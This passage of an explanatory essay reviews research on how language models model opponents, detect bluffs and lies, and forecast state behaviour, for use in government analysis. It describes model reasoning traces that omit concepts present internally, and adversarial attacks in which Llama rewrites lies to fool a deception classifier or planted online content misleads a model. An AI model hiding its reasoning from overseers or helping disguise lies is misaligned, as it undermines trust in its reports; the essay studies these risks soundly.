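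Payne's results also don't establish how overconfident the models were. Each forecast was labelled high, medium or low confidence, but his accuracy table combines all three. Separate figures would show whether high-confidence forecasts were more accurate and how many of them were severe underestimates. Payne instead quotes Claude and Gemini dismissing a danger shortly before they lost. These quotations show that overconfident errors occurred, but not how often, and confident forecasts of restraint that proved correct make less memorable quotations. Even separate figures would allow only a rough check of calibration, because "high" might mean 70% to one model and 95% to another. Payne would have had to ask the models for probabilities to compute a Brier score.

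## Can language models infer an opponent's beliefs and strategy from its moves?

Payne could compare each forecast with the move that followed, but he had only the opponent's written reasoning to explain why it made that move. Other researchers use a short computer program as the opponent, so they know its strategy, how likely it is to make each move on every turn and, in some cases, what it predicts the other player will do. They can then score a language model's estimates against this information. These experiments suggest that models use correct information about an opponent fairly well but are much worse at inferring it from the opponent's moves. What a model writes about its opponent can also differ from what researchers find when they examine the model's internal state.

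In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants or intends. The term comes from a 1978 article on chimpanzees by David Premack and Guy Woodruff. Psychologists usually test this ability with a story, such as one in which Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, Ben moves them to a shelf, and the reader has to say where Anna will look. Language models can often answer such questions, but Tomer Ullman found in 2023 that trivial changes to the stories made the models of that time fail. The models may have been relying on similar stories in their training text. The stories are also fixed, whereas an adversary reacts to what the other side does.

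### Why winning is weak evidence

In a repeated game, a player observes past moves, estimates what the opponent believes, predicts the opponent's next move, works out the best reply and acts. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested several of these steps separately, because a model can succeed at one and fail at another. The game was hide-and-seek with two hiding places, called left and right here. Both players choose at the same time. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses a point if they differ, and the hider's payoff is the reverse.

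A player can do well at this game with inaccurate beliefs about its opponent. If the opponent goes left with probability 0.55, a seeker who estimates 0.95 and a seeker who estimates 0.55 will both go left and win equally often. The score therefore would not reveal that the first seeker is badly overconfident, which would matter if it were advising a government.

Xie and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on examples of good moves. Before the training, it lost about 14 points per 50-round match against the most sophisticated program in its training set, and afterwards it roughly broke even. A version with closely related training also played better, but it still forecast the programs' moves less accurately than a constant forecast of 50% would have.

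A model can also make a good prediction but fail to choose the best reply to it. In a separate set of runs, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B predicted its opponent's next move and then named a reply. It named the best reply to its own prediction in 959 of 1,000 rounds as a hider but in only 394 as a seeker, even though a seeker just has to repeat the predicted move.

### Hide-and-seek with an opponent that reasons about the player

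Three of the programs that Xie and colleagues used differ in how far they reason about the other player. Suppose the language model hides and the program seeks. In ten rounds, the model has hidden on the left seven times and the program has looked on the left six times.

- A level-0 program tracks only the model's habits. It expects the model to hide on the left again, so it looks left.
- A level-1 program assumes that the model is tracking the program's habits. Such a model would expect the program to look left and would hide on the right, so the program looks right.
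- A level-2 program assumes that the model takes it for a level-0 program. Such a model would expect the program to look left, where the model has usually hidden, and would hide on the right. The program therefore looks right.

The level-1 and level-2 programs make the same move here for different reasons, so a player cannot tell them apart from this round. If the program had mostly looked right in the past, the level-1 program would now look left and the level-2 program would still look right. A player needs many such rounds to work out which program it faces. The real programs are harder to identify than this example suggests, because they work with probabilities and choose with some randomness. The level-2 program also allows for the model being a simpler player than the program assumed.

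For live play, Xie and colleagues ran 20 matches of 50 rounds for each pairing and did not tell the language model what kind of opponent it faced. Larger models did not reliably do better. As a seeker against the level-2 program, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 4.9 points per match, while the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0. (Parameters are the internal settings that training adjusts.)

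In a closer test of what a model had inferred, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read the histories of recorded ten-round games. It then estimated how likely the program was to choose a particular side and how likely the program thought the other player was to choose it. Over 24 games, its estimates of the program's belief were typically off by about 16 percentage points (root-mean-square error). Always answering 50% would have given an error of about 11 points.

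The constant guess did well because the programs' beliefs usually stayed fairly close to 50%. If the true figure is 55% and GPT-5.4 answers 80%, it has the direction right but does worse than the constant guess. Some of GPT-5.4's error may therefore have been exaggeration, which would still be a serious fault in an adviser.

GPT-5.4 had little trouble with the programs' arithmetic. Xie and colleagues tested it on 54 decisions across six games, giving it the exact rules and starting values and letting it carry its own calculations forward from round to round. It calculated the program's next move probability almost perfectly for 52 of the 54 decisions. It had difficulty working out the program's beliefs from its moves when it wasn't given the rules.

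They then tested what GPT-5.4 could do with a correct belief, again using six games and 54 decisions. When GPT-5.4 worked from its own estimate of the program's belief, it agreed with the best action in 36 decisions (66.7%). When they supplied the program's true belief, it agreed in 52 (96.3%). A coin toss would agree in about half.

This jump is less impressive than it sounds, because a hider who knows that the seeker expects him on the left also knows that the seeker will probably look left, so the true belief almost gives away the answer. The sample was also small, with only one game for each combination of role and program level, and decisions within the same game are not independent.

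Xie and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 beliefs taken from other games, which lowered its expected payoff by about 0.11 points per round compared with using its own estimates. Government analysts cannot look up what a foreign leader believes, so any belief they give a model is partly a guess. A correct guess may improve the model's advice, but a wrong one may make it worse than if the analyst had given no guess.

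Ten rounds of play contained useful evidence about an opponent, at least for a predictor already familiar with similar opponents. Xie and colleagues trained a separate predictor on other games against the same kinds of program, then gave it the same histories as GPT-5.4. Its forecasts of the next move were typically off by 14 points, compared with 24 for GPT-5.4, which had no earlier games against such opponents to learn from.

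### Does it help to ask for an estimate of the opponent?

Asking a model to describe its opponent before it moves is an obvious remedy, with mixed results so far. In live play against the level-2 program, Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to write down the opponent's strategy, its likely next move and the best reply. GPT-5.4 gained 9 points per match as a hider, meaning it won 9% more of the rounds, but showed no clear gain as a seeker. The same kind of request hurt Qwen2.5-32B against a much simpler program, which repeated a choice after a win and switched after a loss. As a seeker, Qwen2.5-32B scored 27 points less per match than when it gave only its move.

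*SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from a related method, in which the model received a running estimate of its opponent's style of play. Average winnings rose from 0.78 to 0.93 per game in a small version of poker and from 1.44 to 2.05 in a bidding game, but fell slightly in a dice game. The paper also found that a model's estimates of the probability of an opponent's move could range from 10% to 90% in the same poker situation. An analyst who asked only once could not detect this instability.

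### Reading a model's internal state

When a model estimates its opponent poorly, it may have failed to extract the information from the moves, or it may have extracted the information but not reported it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* They used three open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect: Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B.

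The models played three kinds of game. In the matrix games, two players repeatedly chose between actions A and B, and a table gave the points for each combination. The second game was a poker variant with three players, each holding one hidden card from a deck of 20. The third was The Chameleon, in which all players but one know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the group then votes on who doesn't know the word.

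As a model processes a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Sobotka and colleagues recorded one such list just before the model chose its action and applied a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to produce an estimate, such as a 70% chance that the opponent will play A. They set the weights using games in which they knew the right answer, then tested the probe on games they had held back. The probe doesn't change how the model plays.

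The researchers also asked the models the same questions in words. The probe's answers were better than the models' stated answers on four of the five things tested: the opponent's strategy, the theoretically stable way to play a matrix game, an opponent's hidden card and the identity of the Chameleon. The models' stated answers were better on the fifth, the secret word, where the researchers had to use a cruder way of reading the models' internal state.

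The probe might be doing the inference itself. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw facts in the prompt, such as the payoffs and past moves. It nearly matched the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which mostly requires counting past moves. But it did no better than chance at finding the stable way to play or telling which of two types of opponent the model faced. The probe did better on both, so Llama, the model used for this check, had done some of the inference.

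The comparison between internal and stated estimates still gives the probe an advantage, because the researchers fitted it to as many as 2,600 games with known answers, whereas the models had to answer without such practice. Some of the difference may therefore come from the probe's training rather than from knowledge that the models failed to report. An "internal belief" in this research is only information that a probe can extract, and the model may not use it when choosing a move.

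### Slow updating and a weak middle

The internal estimates were also imperfect. For the larger models, the probes were right more than 75% of the time when the models could identify an opponent's type by matching its moves to one of two stated strategies. When each type had one strategy for "red" rounds and another for "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. An adversary that behaves differently in trade disputes and border disputes might pose a similar problem.

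Sobotka and colleagues also compared the models' updates with Bayes' rule. In one of their prompts, the first type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and the second type plays it 63% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, each A multiplies the odds that the opponent is of the second type by 0.63 / 0.28, or 2.25. A player who starts out 50% sure of this should be 69% sure after seeing one A. A player whose log odds change only half as much would be 60% sure.

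The models' internal updates were fairly close to the correct ones at first but became less accurate as the games went on. By round 10 of the matrix games, their correlation with the correct updates had fallen to less than half its initial value. Llama's updates still tended to go in the right direction but became too small. A model with this fault would be slow to notice that a previously restrained opponent had changed. The fault might explain why some models in Payne's nuclear crises were a step behind their opponents, but nobody has tested this.

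Probes also found the opponent's first and latest moves more easily in Llama's internal state than the moves in between. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an adversary could exploit this by cooperating at first, cheating in the middle and cooperating again at the end. They did not test this strategy, however, and a move that is hard for a probe to find may still influence the model's choice.

### Knowing the opponent and playing badly

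Sobotka and colleagues calculated that if each model in the matrix games had chosen the best reply to its own internal estimate of the opponent, its expected payoff would have risen in about 95% of games. Llama's play achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random choice. One reason was a bias toward the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best reply, but when B was the best reply, it gave B a much lower probability that varied widely.

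The 95% figure counts every gain, however small. If a model gives the best action a probability of 0.98, always choosing that action would still improve its expected payoff slightly. Many of the games also required no judgement about the opponent, because the researchers drew the payoffs at random, and in about half of the games one action would yield a higher payoff whatever the opponent did. In the sample prompt, B yields 9.6 instead of 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the opponent plays B. A model that chooses A there has failed to compare the payoffs correctly, whatever it expects the opponent to do. The results therefore show that the models chose badly, but only part of the problem was specific to using beliefs about the opponent.

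Some of these weaknesses are smaller in newer models, at least when they can reason in writing before answering. In an appendix, Sobotka and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with written reasoning, and GPT-5.4 mini without it. The two reasoning models gave much more accurate estimates in almost every test, and their updating deteriorated more slowly. They were better at identifying opponents with separate strategies for red and blue rounds than those with one strategy, the reverse of the open-weight models' pattern. The preference for particular letters mostly disappeared.

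GPT-5.4 mini would have earned a higher payoff by choosing the best reply to its own stated estimate in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. A real crisis offers far more than three actions, so the improvement in the smallest games may not carry over. Outsiders also cannot check whether the newer models' internal estimates are still better than their stated ones, because the companies do not give outsiders access to the models' internal states.

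### Can an analyst trust the written reasoning?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an analyst might hope to learn from this text how a model formed its view of an adversary. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examined the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter open-weight model, in 250 games of iterated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

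The opponent followed one of five fixed strategies, and the model saw only the last ten rounds. The researchers interrupted the model after each sentence of its reasoning, asked it to identify the opponent's strategy and choose an action, and recorded the probability it gave to each option. The table compares its answers before and after reasoning.

| Opponent's strategy | Identified correctly, before → after | Probability of the best action, before → after |
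|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Chooses at random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Cooperates until the model defects, then always defects | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Copies the model's previous move | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

The model played well against the random opponent, although it seldom identified it as random, because defection was the best choice there and the model tended to defect when it was unsure. Its results therefore overstated how well it understood the opponent.

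The model made a more worrying error with the copying opponent, which would have cooperated if the model had kept cooperating. The model often defected, and the opponent defected in return. As these defections filled the ten-round record, the model increasingly mistook the opponent for one that always defects. The result resembled the spiral that Jervis described between states. Part of the error was unavoidable, because the two kinds of opponent look identical after ten rounds of mutual defection. But a good analyst would at least ask whether the opponent had been reacting to the model's defections.

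In 94.6% of the cases where the model ended its reasoning with the wrong answer about the copying opponent, it had favoured the right answer earlier. This figure may exaggerate how often the model knew the right answer and then abandoned it, because the probabilities swung widely from sentence to sentence and the right answer could sometimes have ranked first by luck. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also found that the model expressed less confusion in later rounds whether or not its view of the opponent was correct, so growing confidence in its written reasoning was not a sign that it had learned more.

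They then looked for concepts that were present in the model's internal state but absent from its text. In one round, words related to exploitation appeared internally 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model wrote about exploitation. In 71% of rounds across the games, words about punishment appeared internally but never in the written reasoning. The counting method weakens this as evidence of hidden reasoning, because the researchers counted a word if it was among the top 20 candidates at any point in a long text. They also did not test whether removing the concepts would change the model's actions.

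Even so, these experiments give analysts several reasons not to treat a model's written account of an adversary as a record of what the model has inferred. The account may omit something the model has inferred, or it may explain a choice that had another cause, such as a preference for the letter A. A model's outputs can also be consistent but inaccurate. Xie and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B whose forecasts, recommended replies and moves agreed with each other about 99% of the time, but whose forecasts were less accurate than always answering 50%. An analyst would do better to ask for a numerical forecast of something observable, repeat the question several times and track how accurate the forecasts are.

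### Do models credit people with too much logic?

In a first encounter, a player has no past moves to learn from and has to start from general assumptions about people. Researchers study these assumptions with a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to, say, two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others all work that out and guess 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0. But if the average is 30, the winning number is 20, and a player who expected perfect logic and chose 0 will probably lose. In a 1995 experiment by Rosemarie Nagel, nobody chose 0 and only 6% of people chose a number below 10.

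In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, play 16 versions of the game against groups of people described to them. The models chose more sophisticated numbers than the human participants in the original experiments, and Alekseenko and colleagues concluded that the models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. According to a press release about the study, *AI overestimates how smart people are, according to HSE economists* (2025), the models often play "too smart" and lose.

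This would be much like the error CIA analysts made about Khrushchev in 1962. But a low number is only indirect evidence of what a model assumes about people. The game and its solution appear in many textbooks, so a model might choose a low number because it has memorised the answer, 0. The models also failed to recognise the best strategy in the two-player version, where the lower number always wins and a player doesn't need to predict the opponent's choice. A more direct test would be to ask a model what numbers it expects people to choose and compare its answer with their actual choices.

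Evidence from another game points in the opposite direction. Two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets 20 extra units. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. People typically choose 17. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) reports that the models it tested consistently reasoned less deeply than people. If their choices reflected their expectations, these models underestimated how deeply their opponents would reason.

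The models in both studies are old, and newer ones may behave differently. The direction of the error seems to depend on the game, so officials could not correct for it just by assuming that a foreign leader will be less rational than a model predicts. They could instead ask the model separately what a perfectly rational leader would do and what this leader is likely to do, and examine its evidence closely if the answers are always the same.

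## Can language models tell a bluff from a sincere threat?

A bluff is a kind of lie, because the sender announces an action it does not intend to take. Researchers have tested language models as lie detectors on interviews, written statements and games. The models usually did only slightly better than chance, and changing their instructions mostly affected how readily they suspected a lie, not how well they told lies from truths. A detector built for the board game Diplomacy was almost always right when it flagged a lie, but it missed three out of four lies.

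### Why a high score on lies can be worthless

When a judge is asked to flag bluffs, flagging a bluff is a hit and flagging a sincere threat is a false alarm. The judge may also have a response bias, a tendency to favor one answer regardless of the evidence. A judge with a lie bias flags too many sincere threats, while one with a truth bias misses too many bluffs.

Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judge whether people in recordings were lying, across 12 experiments. In one experiment, the model correctly judged 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths (Higley 2025, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*). The table compares these rates with the human average and two invented judges. The human figures come from *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo 2006), which pooled studies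 covering 24,483 people.

| Judge | Lies flagged (hits) | Truths flagged (false alarms) | Accuracy if half are lies | Accuracy if 10% are lies | Share of flags that are correct if 10% are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: flags 95% of statements at random | 95% | 95% | 50% | 14% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one experiment | 86% | 81% | 53% | 26% | 11% |
| People, on average | 47% | 39% | 54% | 60% | 12% |
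| Invented: a good judge | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 31% |

Gemini flagged truths almost as often as lies, so although it caught far more of the lies than people do, its flag would raise an analyst's estimate that a statement is a lie from 10% to only 11%. Even the good judge's flags would be wrong more than two times in three, because there are far more truths than lies. When Markowitz and Levine gave Gemini interviews with a realistically small share of liars, its accuracy fell to 15.9%. People score above 70% on that material.

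### New instructions, new bias

Language models can also be biased towards believing people. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) reported an earlier experiment in which models called 67% to 99% of statements true, depending on the prompt, compared with 59% to 64% for people. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed both biases in the 2025 experiments. It judged that more than three-quarters of the people in cheating interrogations were lying, but that 71.7% of statements about friends were true.

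In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) then tried to improve the judgements with theory. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main principles of one of seven theories of deception. In half the runs, they also gave the models relevant passages from the research literature. The 700 statements were hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. The researchers knew from the original studies which were lies.

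The models were right 54.6% of the time overall, almost exactly the human average. Without the research passages, they correctly judged 62.1% of truths and 43.8% of lies. The passages made no difference to overall accuracy, but the choice of theory had a large effect on bias. Models given truth-default theory, which holds that people are honest and believe each other by default, called 88.1% of statements true. Models given the verifiability approach, which looks for details that somebody could check, called only 32.2% true.

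Markowitz and Levine list truth-default theory among the most accurate, at 57.9%. It ranks that high because about 59% of the statements were true, and models using the theory judged most statements true. They got 88.7% of truths and 12.8% of lies right, which averages 50.8%, about the same as a coin toss. Theories about the content of a text did help a little. The same calculation gives 59% for the verifiability approach and 60% for a theory that looks for rich detail and complications in an account. But with the detail theory and no research passages, the models reached 71% on hotel reviews and only 52% on opinions about friends, neither of which is much like a foreign minister's threat.

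Asking a model to reason step by step has a similar effect on bias. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that models tended to answer "truthful" when given simple instructions, but step-by-step instructions shifted the smaller ones towards "deceptive". A government could therefore accidentally make its model more or less likely to judge a statement deceptive by rewriting the prompt.

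Programs trained on labelled lies and truths do better. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 3,653 such programs, which had an average accuracy of 74.4%. Accuracy drops when a lie is part of a mostly true account, as lies in official statements often are. In *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), the best program, a language model with extra training on such accounts, reached 64%. These programs also need many examples with known answers, but historians still argue about which past threats were bluffs.

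### Diplomacy and offers that are too good to be true

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players, each commanding a European power, compete for territory. Players make promises in private messages, then reveal their moves at the same time, so a player can promise support and attack instead. In twelve games between people, the players marked each message they sent as truthful or a lie. They marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, or about 5%.

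*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used these games to test whether a program can spot an offer that is too good to be true. Its detector relies on Cicero, an AI system from Meta that plays Diplomacy at a human level and can estimate how well each player will do after any set of moves. If Austria asks Italy for help and promises not to attack, the detector calculates three quantities, shown here with invented scores.

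- The bait is what Italy gains by agreeing if Austria keeps its word. If Italy's prospects are 5 under its own plan and 7 under the deal, the bait is 2.
- The switch is what Italy loses if it agrees and Austria betrays it. If Italy's prospects then fall from 7 to 3, the switch is 4.
- The edge is what a treacherous Austria gains because Italy agreed. If Austria would reach 8 by attacking a trusting Italy and 5 by attacking an Italy that followed its own plan, the edge is 3.

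A small trained program combined these numbers with the text of the message. On 1,000 test messages containing 80 lies, it flagged 20 messages, and 19 of those were lies. For comparison, Wongkamjan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, the message, the position on the board and the moves Cicero predicted for the sender. Llama flagged 45.5% of all messages. It caught 55% of the lies, but only 9.5% of the messages it flagged were lies, compared with 8% if it had flagged messages at random. It often treated any difference between a promise and Cicero's prediction as a lie, although an honest player may prefer a different move from the one Cicero predicted. A larger model might avoid that mistake.

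The detector also worked on games between people and Cicero, where 73% of its flags were correct. The players in those games had not labelled their lies, so human reviewers compared each promise with the sender's final moves. Under this standard, a player who changed his mind counts as a liar.

The method would be hard to apply to states. Every Diplomacy player wants to control the map's key cities, and Cicero could learn the value of a betrayal from a huge number of games. An analyst would first have to estimate what a foreign leader wants, which the CIA got wrong about Khrushchev. The detector also needs a concrete offer to evaluate. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal that it could turn into moves.

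### Hidden-role games

Researchers now commonly test language models with Werewolf, Mafia and Avalon, party games in which some players secretly belong to a hostile team and lie to stay hidden. Google DeepMind added Werewolf to a public benchmark in February 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). The game assigns the roles, so researchers know who is hostile, though a hostile player can also make true statements.

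In *Looking Into The Past*, Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether individual messages from 20 games of Avalon between people were truthful. The messages already had deception labels, although Clay and colleagues found it hard to label them reliably themselves. About 82% of the messages were truthful, so always answering "true" would have been about 82% accurate. Gemini was 38% accurate when given only the message and 70% accurate when also given the earlier conversation.

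That large apparent gain from context came mostly from a reversal in Gemini's bias, from calling most statements lies to calling most of them true. Gemini barely improved at telling the two apart, as the average of its accuracy on truths and its accuracy on lies rose only from 52.0% to 52.5%. These figures imply that it got roughly 30% of truths and 74% of lies right without the conversation, and 79% of truths and 26% of lies right with it.

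Models do somewhat better at picking out hostile players from a whole conversation. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) gave GPT-4-Turbo transcripts of Mafia games with the roles removed and asked it to name the two mafia members. It named at least one correctly in 58.6% of samples from human games, where guessing would succeed 40.3% of the time. In games between AI players, it succeeded in 52.3% of samples, compared with 37.8% for guessing.

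Models can differ greatly in how well they judge who is lying. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, ran 14,000 games of a shortened Mafia. The detective knows who the killer is, the killer denies it, and a villager who knows neither player's role has to vote against one of them. As the villager, xAI's Grok 3 Mini chose correctly 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%, no better than chance. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it was leaning towards believing the detective, then voted against her. Yet it had been the most accurate forecaster in Payne's nuclear crises.

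Grok's high score may come from a simple rule, such as believing whoever first claims to have investigated someone, rather than from a talent for spotting lies. That rule could work well in this game because the detective always knows the truth and usually announces it, but it would leave a villager vulnerable to a liar who makes accusations.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness in Werewolf in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* They had 40 versions of openly available models read game histories up to an accusation, rate the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf), and report how the accusation changed their view. When a model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by about the same amount whether the accuser was a villager (0.94) or a wolf (0.96).

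The equal shifts are reasonable in themselves, because an observer who trusts two accusers equally has little reason to treat them differently. The models' mistake was trusting the wolf in the first place. The larger models made better use of their distrust. When a wolf they already suspected accused someone, they became slightly less suspicious of the accused, while the smallest models still became more suspicious. Yang and colleagues did not test the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

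*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), another Werewolf study, deserves little weight. It reports that models judged each other's honesty with 52% accuracy, but it relied on the speaking model's own report to determine whether a statement was honest, and its summary and results give different numbers of statements analysed.

### From lying players to governments

Detecting a lie means finding a gap between what a speaker says and what the speaker believes. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), AI players wrote down a private plan, made a public promise and then acted, so the researchers could separate planned lies from changes of course. In the games with the most broken promises, the private plans had already described more than 90% of the breaches. The same model could be almost entirely honest in one game and break nearly every promise in another. If governments are similar, honesty in trade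 talks is weak evidence of honesty about a border. But nobody can read a government's private plan at the time, and the government may not have one.

As Schelling noted, leaders may also mean a threat and later back down. The analyst in Belmark gives Arden's threat a 30% chance of being sincere. Suppose that leaders who mean such threats carry them out 60% of the time, and that bluffers end up fighting anyway 10% of the time. The chance of war if Belmark sends its troops is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 25%. If a perfect lie detector showed that Arden's leaders were sincere, the estimate would rise to 60%, a large change that would still leave Belmark unsure whether Arden would fight.

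Many threats also lack the features that lie detectors use. Much of the research assumes that people who remember an event describe it with more sensory detail than people who invent one. A threat is about the future, and a team of officials may have drafted it without knowing what the leader will decide. Researchers have had some success detecting when people lie about their intentions, but those people knew their own plans. Governments also often keep threats vague on purpose. A warning of "serious consequences" commits the sender to almost nothing, so it can hardly be false.

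For these reasons, a costly act such as mobilising troops may be better evidence than any choice of words. The Diplomacy results also suggest this, since the successful detector relied on what each player stood to gain from betrayal. An analyst might therefore learn more by asking a model what Arden would gain or lose by backing down than by asking whether Arden's statement sounds sincere.

### An adversary who knows that a model is reading

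A government that expects a model to read its statements can tailor them to the model. Pfründer and colleagues tested a simple version of this. They trained a classifier to tell true personal stories from invented ones. They then asked people and Meta's language model Llama 3.3 to reword the stories so that the classifier would misjudge them. Each had up to ten attempts per story and saw the classifier's verdict after every one.

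Llama made 90.6% of the lies pass as truths, while people managed 52.7%. It made only 4.2% of the truths look like lies, compared with 52.2% for people. A bluffing government wants its lies to look true, which is the task Llama did well. Even when the researchers asked Llama only to paraphrase, without mentioning deception, the classifier accepted 35.4% of the reworded lies. Pfründer and colleagues warn that translating or summarising a lie might have the same effect, and intelligence analysts often work from translations and summaries.

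The experiment used a single classifier, not a chat model, and its stories were about everyday life. The attackers also received feedback that a foreign government would not normally get, though a government could practise on a public model if it guessed which one its adversary used.

If rewriting of this kind becomes routine, wording will lose much of its value as evidence. Suppose Belmark's model rates 60% of sincere threats as sincere, but only 30% of bluffs. A rating of "sincere" then doubles the odds that Arden means the threat. If Arden can use AI to get 60% of its bluffs rated as sincere too, the rating no longer changes the odds.

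The claim that troop movements and planted online text can fool a model rests on argument rather than experiments. If Arden knows that Belmark's model counts vehicles in satellite images and reads posts from border towns, it can park decoys near the border and pay people to write about convoys. Posts cost almost nothing, so a model that relies on them is easy to fool. Moving a real brigade is a costly signal, which a bluffer is less likely to send. Deception could also backfire, because Arden can't be sure how the model will react. A show of force meant to extract a concession might convince Belmark that an attack is coming and lead it to strike first.

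Someone could also earn a model's trust first and then feed it misleading content, as Yang and colleagues point out. Arden might supply accurate information through a source for years, then use that source to pass on one false report when the stakes are highest. Human analysts can be fooled this way too. But if several governments rely on the same few models, a deception that fools one government may fool them all.

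### Comparing words with later conduct

Models can read far more than a human team, which could offset some of these weaknesses. A model could go through every public threat a government has made in fifty years, in the original language, and look for what the government did next. Analysts could use the results to estimate how often bluffers mobilise or how often threats of a certain kind lead to action. They now base these estimates mostly on general knowledge.

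Games of Diplomacy offer some evidence that a record of kept and broken commitments is a better guide to reliability than players' impressions. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), people played 24 games against each other and the AI system Cicero. They told each other 45 deliberate lies and correctly identified only five. They also suspected Cicero of lying more often than they suspected other people, although people broke their commitments more often than Cicero did.

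Compiling the same record for states would take more judgement. A threat that succeeds doesn't have to be carried out, so a model that treated every threat without a war as a bluff would misclassify sincere threats that worked. The model would also have to decide whether sanctions fulfilled a warning of "serious consequences". Historians could dispute any of these decisions, but they could at least check them one by one, which they cannot do with a model's judgement that a statement sounds sincere.

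An adversary could also manipulate its record by keeping many low-stakes promises before breaking a high-stakes one, much as Claude's actions matched its signals at low stakes and exceeded them at high stakes in Payne's games. Counting kept and broken promises separately for low and high stakes would reveal the pattern, but only if the adversary had already faced high stakes often enough.

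## How accurate and how overconfident are forecasts of what real states will do?

Results from games don't show whether a model can forecast what real governments will do. Researchers can test this by asking for the probability of a visible act, such as a missile launch or a ceasefire, and waiting to see what happens. As of late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions in public tournaments. Those questions range from car sales to elections, though, and there is much less evidence on forecasts of wars and threats.

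### The human record

According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He spent the next two decades collecting and checking experts' forecasts. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that, on average, 284 experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules.

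Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers later led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited more than 2,000 people to forecast world politics. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. The project's most accurate participants, the "superforecasters", became the usual standard for judging AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions.

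Professional analysts have a better record than Tetlock's experts. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very well calibrated. Some were directly about intent. In the magazine Policy Options, Mandel gave the example of a forecast that there was a 1 in 10 chance of either of two countries deciding to launch an offensive war within six months.

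In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman (2025) found that national security officials were overconfident. He asked 1,894 military officers and civilians from more than forty NATO allies and partners how likely various statements were to be true. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. The first error is larger than the second, so the officials were especially prone to believing things that were false. Friedman thinks the same tendency may lead governments to exaggerate threats.

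He compared his results with those of Mandel and Barnes and with two studies of US intelligence, one by Nicholas Miller and one by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner.

| Whose judgements | Number | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project volunteers | nearly 1 million | Moderate overconfidence: "95%" came true about 85% of the time |
| Canadian intelligence analysts (Mandel and Barnes) | 1,514 | Underconfidence |
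| US estimates of nuclear proliferation (Miller) | 199 | Strong overconfidence at first, then improvement |
| US intelligence analysts (Stastny and Lehner) | 99 | Overconfidence on some subjects, underconfidence on others |
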